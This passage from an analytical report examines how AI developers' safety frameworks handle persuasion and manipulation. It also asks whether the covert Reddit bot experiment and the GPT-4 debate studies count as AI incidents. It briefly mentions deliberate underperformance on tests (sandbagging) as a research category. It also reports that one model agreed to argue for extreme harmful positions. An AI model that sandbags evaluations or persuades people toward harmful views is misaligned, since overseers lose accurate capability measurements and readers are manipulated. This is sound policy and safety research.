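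A risk must meet all five criteria, which are partly modelled on Meta's safety framework. OpenAI did not say which ones persuasion failed. The table applies the criteria to the evidence from the experiments.

| Criterion | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path to severe harm exists | Arguably, for instance through incitement to violence |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful. Tests track opinions, and nobody has linked those to deaths or economic damage |
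| Severe: the harm could reach the scale above | Hard to show from shifts of about ten points in opinion |
| Net new: not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, since human persuaders are slow and expensive |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not, since more than half of the measured effect fades within a month |

On these criteria, OpenAI's decision is defensible. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) also thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a less clear-cut risk than helping someone make a biological weapon. Another expert told the magazine that the downgrade was a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI's motive was simply revenue.

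The stronger criticism is that OpenAI could have made persuasion a "research category", the new framework's label for capabilities that do not meet its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI gave this label to nuclear risks and deliberate underperformance on tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that persuasion did not get even this status. In February OpenAI had said that its tests missed much of what makes persuasion dangerous. That is a reason to develop better tests, which a research category would have committed OpenAI to doing.

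OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion, but it would no longer specifically evaluate its models for persuasive ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Outsiders lost a regular, if flawed, series of measurements just as the models were improving. In January 2025, OpenAI had not rated o3-mini "high", partly because the model did not outperform top human writers. The 2026 experiments found that newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were collectively more persuasive than elite debaters in live conversation. If OpenAI had kept the old category, it would have had to explain why such models did not rate "high".

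The revision also changed how OpenAI treats models that it or others have trained further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in the same Fortune article that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the new text, if the original model was below the "high" threshold, the fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless it can be expected to be significantly more capable. The evidence is mixed on whether further training makes models more persuasive. The Reddit team's fine-tuned GPT-4o did worse than the untuned combination of models, but a reward model made a small Llama about 50% more persuasive.

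No document connects the revision to the Reddit experiment or to the GPT-4 debates. OpenAI mentions neither in its explanation for dropping persuasion, and it had made its doubts public before even the moderators knew about the bots. The close timing is most likely a coincidence.

### Harmful manipulation in later frameworks

Google DeepMind, whose models did not write the Reddit comments, moved in the opposite direction five months later by announcing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model externally, the company must show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

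The announcement attributes the new threshold to the company's own research on manipulation and mentions neither the debates nor Reddit. It also gives no figure for a substantial change in belief, so the definition leaves unclear whether a shift of ten points would count. In April 2026 the company added lower warning levels in "certain domains" but did not specify in that announcement whether manipulation was one of them.

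Anthropic appears to have relied on usage rules and research instead of a threshold for persuasion, at least until spring 2025. The LessWrong essay, written after OpenAI revised its framework, describes persuasion as missing from other labs' comparable frameworks.

In May 2026 OpenAI began listing manipulation as a risk again, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework explains how the company meets its obligations under a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code supplements the EU's AI Act and covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models. OpenAI lists cyber offence, loss of control, biological and other weapons, and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election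 interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators states that the reason for its policy is legal compliance. Its bar for severe harm is far lower than in OpenAI's own framework, and includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI does not say that the code alone required it to include manipulation. But it left that risk out of its own framework and included it in the one for regulators, so the law is the most likely explanation.

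So far the listing commits OpenAI to little. The company describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it judges this partly by the tiers. Without tiers for manipulation, it is hard to see what test result could delay a release.

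Monitoring makes sense for influence operations because the danger comes from thousands of accounts working together, which a test of one conversation would miss. But it only works if the developer spots the misuse, and the Reddit team used OpenAI's models for months without being stopped. Developers also can't monitor someone who runs a downloaded model. Testing before release would at least show the public how persuasive a new model is, whoever ends up using it.

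OpenAI may soon change the Preparedness Framework. When it published the governance document, it said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Nothing OpenAI has said about the rewrite suggests that persuasion will return to the framework.

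A company's formal policy can be a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would agree to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without jailbreaking, although Google DeepMind was the company with a formal threshold for manipulation.

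These results measure the models' willingness to persuade, so they do not show which model would have changed the most minds. They also cover extreme requests, and a model that refuses those can still argue freely about ordinary politics, as GPT and Claude models did in the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders.

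## Whether the capability or the deployment was the incident

The developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion as an ability of the model, while the moderators of r/changemyview complained about what people had done with models. The organizations that track AI harms define "incident" more narrowly than people might in conversation. By their definitions, the covert deployment on Reddit was an incident, and the persuasive ability that GPT-4 showed in the debates was a hazard.

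### Three definitions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Three definitions matter most here.

The first comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of these harms:

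- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of how critical infrastructure is managed and operated
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined the same way as an AI incident, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" an incident and has not yet caused harm. Deliberate misuse counts as use, and near misses count as hazards.

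The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported AI harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. If the alleged harm "has yet to occur or be detected", the guide calls it an issue, which is close to what the OECD calls a hazard. The database is more inclusive than the OECD because it accepts harm that is only alleged and counts near misses as incidents.

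The third definition is the legal one in Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance. Under the Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is "serious" if it leads, even indirectly, to someone's death or serious damage to their health, to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed, to serious harm to property or the environment, or to an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Harm to communities is not on the list, so damage to an online forum would not be enough by itself. The clause on fundamental rights, however, does not include the word "serious".

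### How the two cases fit

| Definition | GPT-4 debates | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Incident, if deception and profiling count as harm |
| AI Incident Database | Issue at most | Incident |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Possibly a serious incident, if the profiling broke EU law |

The debates are easier to judge because participants agreed to argue with someone and learned afterwards whether their opponent was an AI. Changing a person's mind in a debate they signed up for does not harm them, but someone could misuse the same ability.

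The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news about AI and labels it automatically. The OECD's *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024) labels the debate study a hazard because the harms it warns about had not occurred. Its *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns* (2026) gives the same label to more recent warnings about personalized chatbots.

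These labels are weak evidence, because language models assign them and the OECD says the labels do not represent its official views. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, GPT-4o has sorted events into incidents and hazards since November 2024, and the OECD is using it to relabel older entries. GPT-4o may have labelled the news about its predecessor's debates with people. The monitor does not appear to have an entry for the Reddit experiment.

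Whether that experiment meets the OECD's definition depends on what counts as harm. Users and moderators reported distress, which would count as harm to health. A loss of trust on the forum would also count, because the OECD's idea of a community includes people who share an activity. Nobody has measured either. As for rights, Reddit's chief legal officer said the experiment violated "human rights norms", according to ZME Science. He was speaking for a company that was preparing legal demands, and no authority is known to have found a violation.

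Someone who agrees with the University of Zurich that the risks were minimal could call the experiment a hazard rather than an incident. That seems wrong, because the researchers deceived people with false testimony and guessed strangers' ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Those acts wronged people whether or not anyone was traumatized. The AI Incident Database avoids most of this argument by requiring only an allegation of harm.

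The profiling is the relevant part of the experiment under the EU's definition. EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, and some of the profiled users may have lived in the EU. The developers' usage rules would not necessarily exclude the case, because the draft guidance also addresses harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. However, the question is hypothetical because the experiment ended before the Act's reporting duties applied.

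### How the database recorded the Reddit case

The AI Incident Database covers the Reddit experiment as *Incident 1043*. The entry's title describes an "Unauthorized AI Study Involving Fabricated Identities" and does not mention persuasive ability. The description lists false identities, profiling, emotional manipulation, broken rules and a change of method without a new ethics review. It mentions persuasion only as the subject of the research and gives no success rate.

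The entry also attributes the study to "purported" University of Zurich researchers. That caution was justified, because the university later said the lead researcher had left before the study began.

Classification software placed the case under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and marked it as intentional and caused by humans. The title, description and classification all attribute the problem to what people did with the models. They reflect one editor's judgment and one program's output, and either could be wrong.

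The incident is dated 26 April 2025, when the moderators told users about the experiment, although the bots had started posting in November 2024. Atherton and McGregor prefer to use the date when harm first occurred, but according to the entry, nobody had confirmed when the experiment started. The choice of date probably reflects this missing information more than a view that the disclosure was the incident.

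### Four readings of what went wrong

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what the incident was. There are four main positions:

- The deployment was the incident. The researchers wronged the forum's users by posting undisclosed AI comments under false identities.
- The capability was a hazard, and the experiments revealed it. The important discovery is that models anyone can use are persuasive.
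- The Reddit case was research misconduct. The models did what the researchers wanted, so the fault lies with the researchers and their ethics review.
- The deployment and the capability form one event, because the models' ability is what made the deception effective.

The university's response best fits the view that the incident was research misconduct. Retraction Watch reported that the university warned the principal investigator but stood by its approval of the study.

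One way to test these readings is to change one fact at a time and ask whether the incident would remain.

The researchers would have deceived the people they replied to, and profiled some of them, even if the comments had persuaded nobody. Most of the discussions came close to that case. By the researchers' later totals, about twelve in every thirteen comments earned no delta. Those posters may still have spent time answering someone who did not exist. An account that treated persuasion as the core of the incident would leave out most of the people deceived.

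If everyone had consented and the delta rates had stayed the same, the persuasive ability would have been the same, but there would have been no incident. The rates would have been a research finding, like the 81% higher odds in the debates. In practice, consent might have changed the rates by putting people on their guard, and it would also have had to cover people who only read the comments.

Together, these two changes are good evidence that persuasion was neither necessary nor sufficient for the incident, which supports treating the deployment as the incident and the capability as a separate hazard.

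Research misconduct explains which professional duties the researchers broke, and is compatible with calling the deployment an AI incident. If a political consultancy had posted the same comments, it would have had no ethics committee to ignore, so nobody could have accused it of research misconduct, but it would have wronged the forum's users just as much. The deployment can also count as an incident even though the models worked as intended. Atherton and McGregor count a scam that uses a deepfake as misuse even if the software worked as designed.

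The researchers could have written every comment themselves. At 10 to 15 comments a day and a median of 226 words, that comes to roughly 2,300 to 3,400 words a day, which a small team could manage. The invented abuse survivor would have been just as false if a person had written the comments. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without AI, and some of it would have. But users also objected to having argued with a machine without knowing it, which could not have happened without AI. That objection is enough to make the experiment an AI incident, although much of the wrong was ordinary lying.

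The single-event reading is partly right, because the deception required a model capable enough to pass as human. Readers would have spotted obvious gibberish, and the experiment would soon have failed. But the delta rate measures persuasion, which is a separate ability. GPT-4 was persuasive in the debates even though about three in four people recognized it as an AI, and on Reddit most comments seem to have passed as human without earning a delta.

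### The size of the harm

Changing one fact at a time shows whether there would still have been an incident, but is much less useful for judging how bad it would have been. Someone who changes their mind about sexual violence because of a comment by an invented survivor has been misled about the evidence and may repeat the mistake to others, so they are worse off than someone who ignores the comment.

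Suppose bots send 1,000 people a deceptive comment each. At the 2.7% success rate that the Reddit team calculated for humans, 27 people change their view because of a lie. At 7.7%, the overall rate implied by the researchers' later totals, 77 people do. In both cases, all 1,000 people are deceived about the author. The real gap between models and humans is uncertain, but a more persuasive model can make the same deception more harmful.

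How much this matters depends on what the bots argue for. The Reddit bots did not push everyone in one direction. If they had all discouraged vaccination, persuasion could have done far more damage than the deception alone, and the single-event reading would be much more convincing. For the Reddit experiment, persuasive ability is better understood as affecting the severity of the incident.

### Whether to record capabilities too

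The best argument for recording capability findings is that the models were already public, so anyone could use them to persuade people without being noticed. The researchers who ran the Reddit experiment used this argument to defend it in a statement quoted by ZME Science, saying malicious actors could "already exploit at scale" the same ability, for example to manipulate elections.

The way the experiment came to light supports them. The moderators learned of it only because the researchers told them, which someone running a real influence campaign would not do. A catalogue of only known deployments would mostly cover operators who confessed or were careless, and readers could mistake a lack of entries for a lack of manipulation.

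Computer security also offers a precedent in the CVE program, a public list of software vulnerabilities. It lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, because waiting for an attack would defeat its purpose. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the program inspired the database. The database likewise aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur.

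The objection is that an average effect is not an event and has no identifiable victim. Nobody can say which participants in the debates would have answered differently if they had debated a person, and none suffered apparent harm, so there is nobody to notify or compensate. The comparison with software flaws also has limits. A company can usually patch a flaw without removing a useful feature, but persuasion is harder to remove because a model that explains facts well will sometimes change people's minds.

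The lack of a victim is a stronger objection to calling the debate study an incident than its use of an average. In April 2026, the OECD monitor labelled a study of the companion chatbot Replika an incident. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland had analysed Reddit posts and interviews and linked prolonged use to worse anxiety and depression. The study described a pattern across many users, but it concerned harm that people had apparently already suffered. Atherton and McGregor would probably classify it as an issue, because they treat aggregate studies that way unless the studies identify particular cases. The debate study would not qualify as an incident under either approach.

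Recording persuasion studies separately from incidents solves most of the problem. The AI Incident Database created its "issues" category for reports of weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, such as a demonstration that altered street signs can fool image-recognition software. Persuasion studies fit well there, and filing them as issues or hazards makes the risk visible. If they were counted as incidents, harm would appear to rise whenever researchers ran more experiments.

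### What depends on the label

The label affects who has to report the case, who has to answer for it, and what changes afterwards.

| Treated as | Who must report it | Who answers for it | What gets fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized deployment | Developers, if EU rules on serious incidents apply | The researchers and any institution responsible for them | Bot detection and disclosure rules |
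| Dangerous capability | Nobody, under the rules on serious incidents | The developers | Model training, testing and monitoring |
| Research misconduct | Depends on the institution's rules | The researchers and their institution | Ethics review |

The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to report incidents, unlike entries in the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to a national authority, which can lead to investigations and corrective measures. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, for which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a deadline of 15 days for infringements of fundamental rights, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In July 2026 the EU gave companies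 more time to meet some of the Act's other obligations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

These rules would work poorly for a repeat of the Reddit experiment. The duty to report would fall on the model's developer, which might not know that anything had happened. The researchers, and later the moderators and the university, knew the most about the original experiment, but the duty for general-purpose models does not apply to them.

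The database entry for Incident 1043 also makes it hard to hold the developers to account. It lists the researchers as the deployer but gives the developer only as "Large language model developers", although the team's draft named the models. Someone searching the database for incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta could miss this one. The entry could name the companies without blaming them, since Atherton and McGregor stress that a system can be implicated even if its developer did nothing unlawful.

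The label matters most for prevention. Stricter ethics review might stop another university team, but it wouldn't stop a political campaign or a fraudster. Better bot detection could work against all three. Developers could also train models to refuse to write false personal testimony for real discussions. This would target the comments that caused the most anger without making models worse at explaining facts. However, such requests would often be hard to distinguish from requests for a short story.
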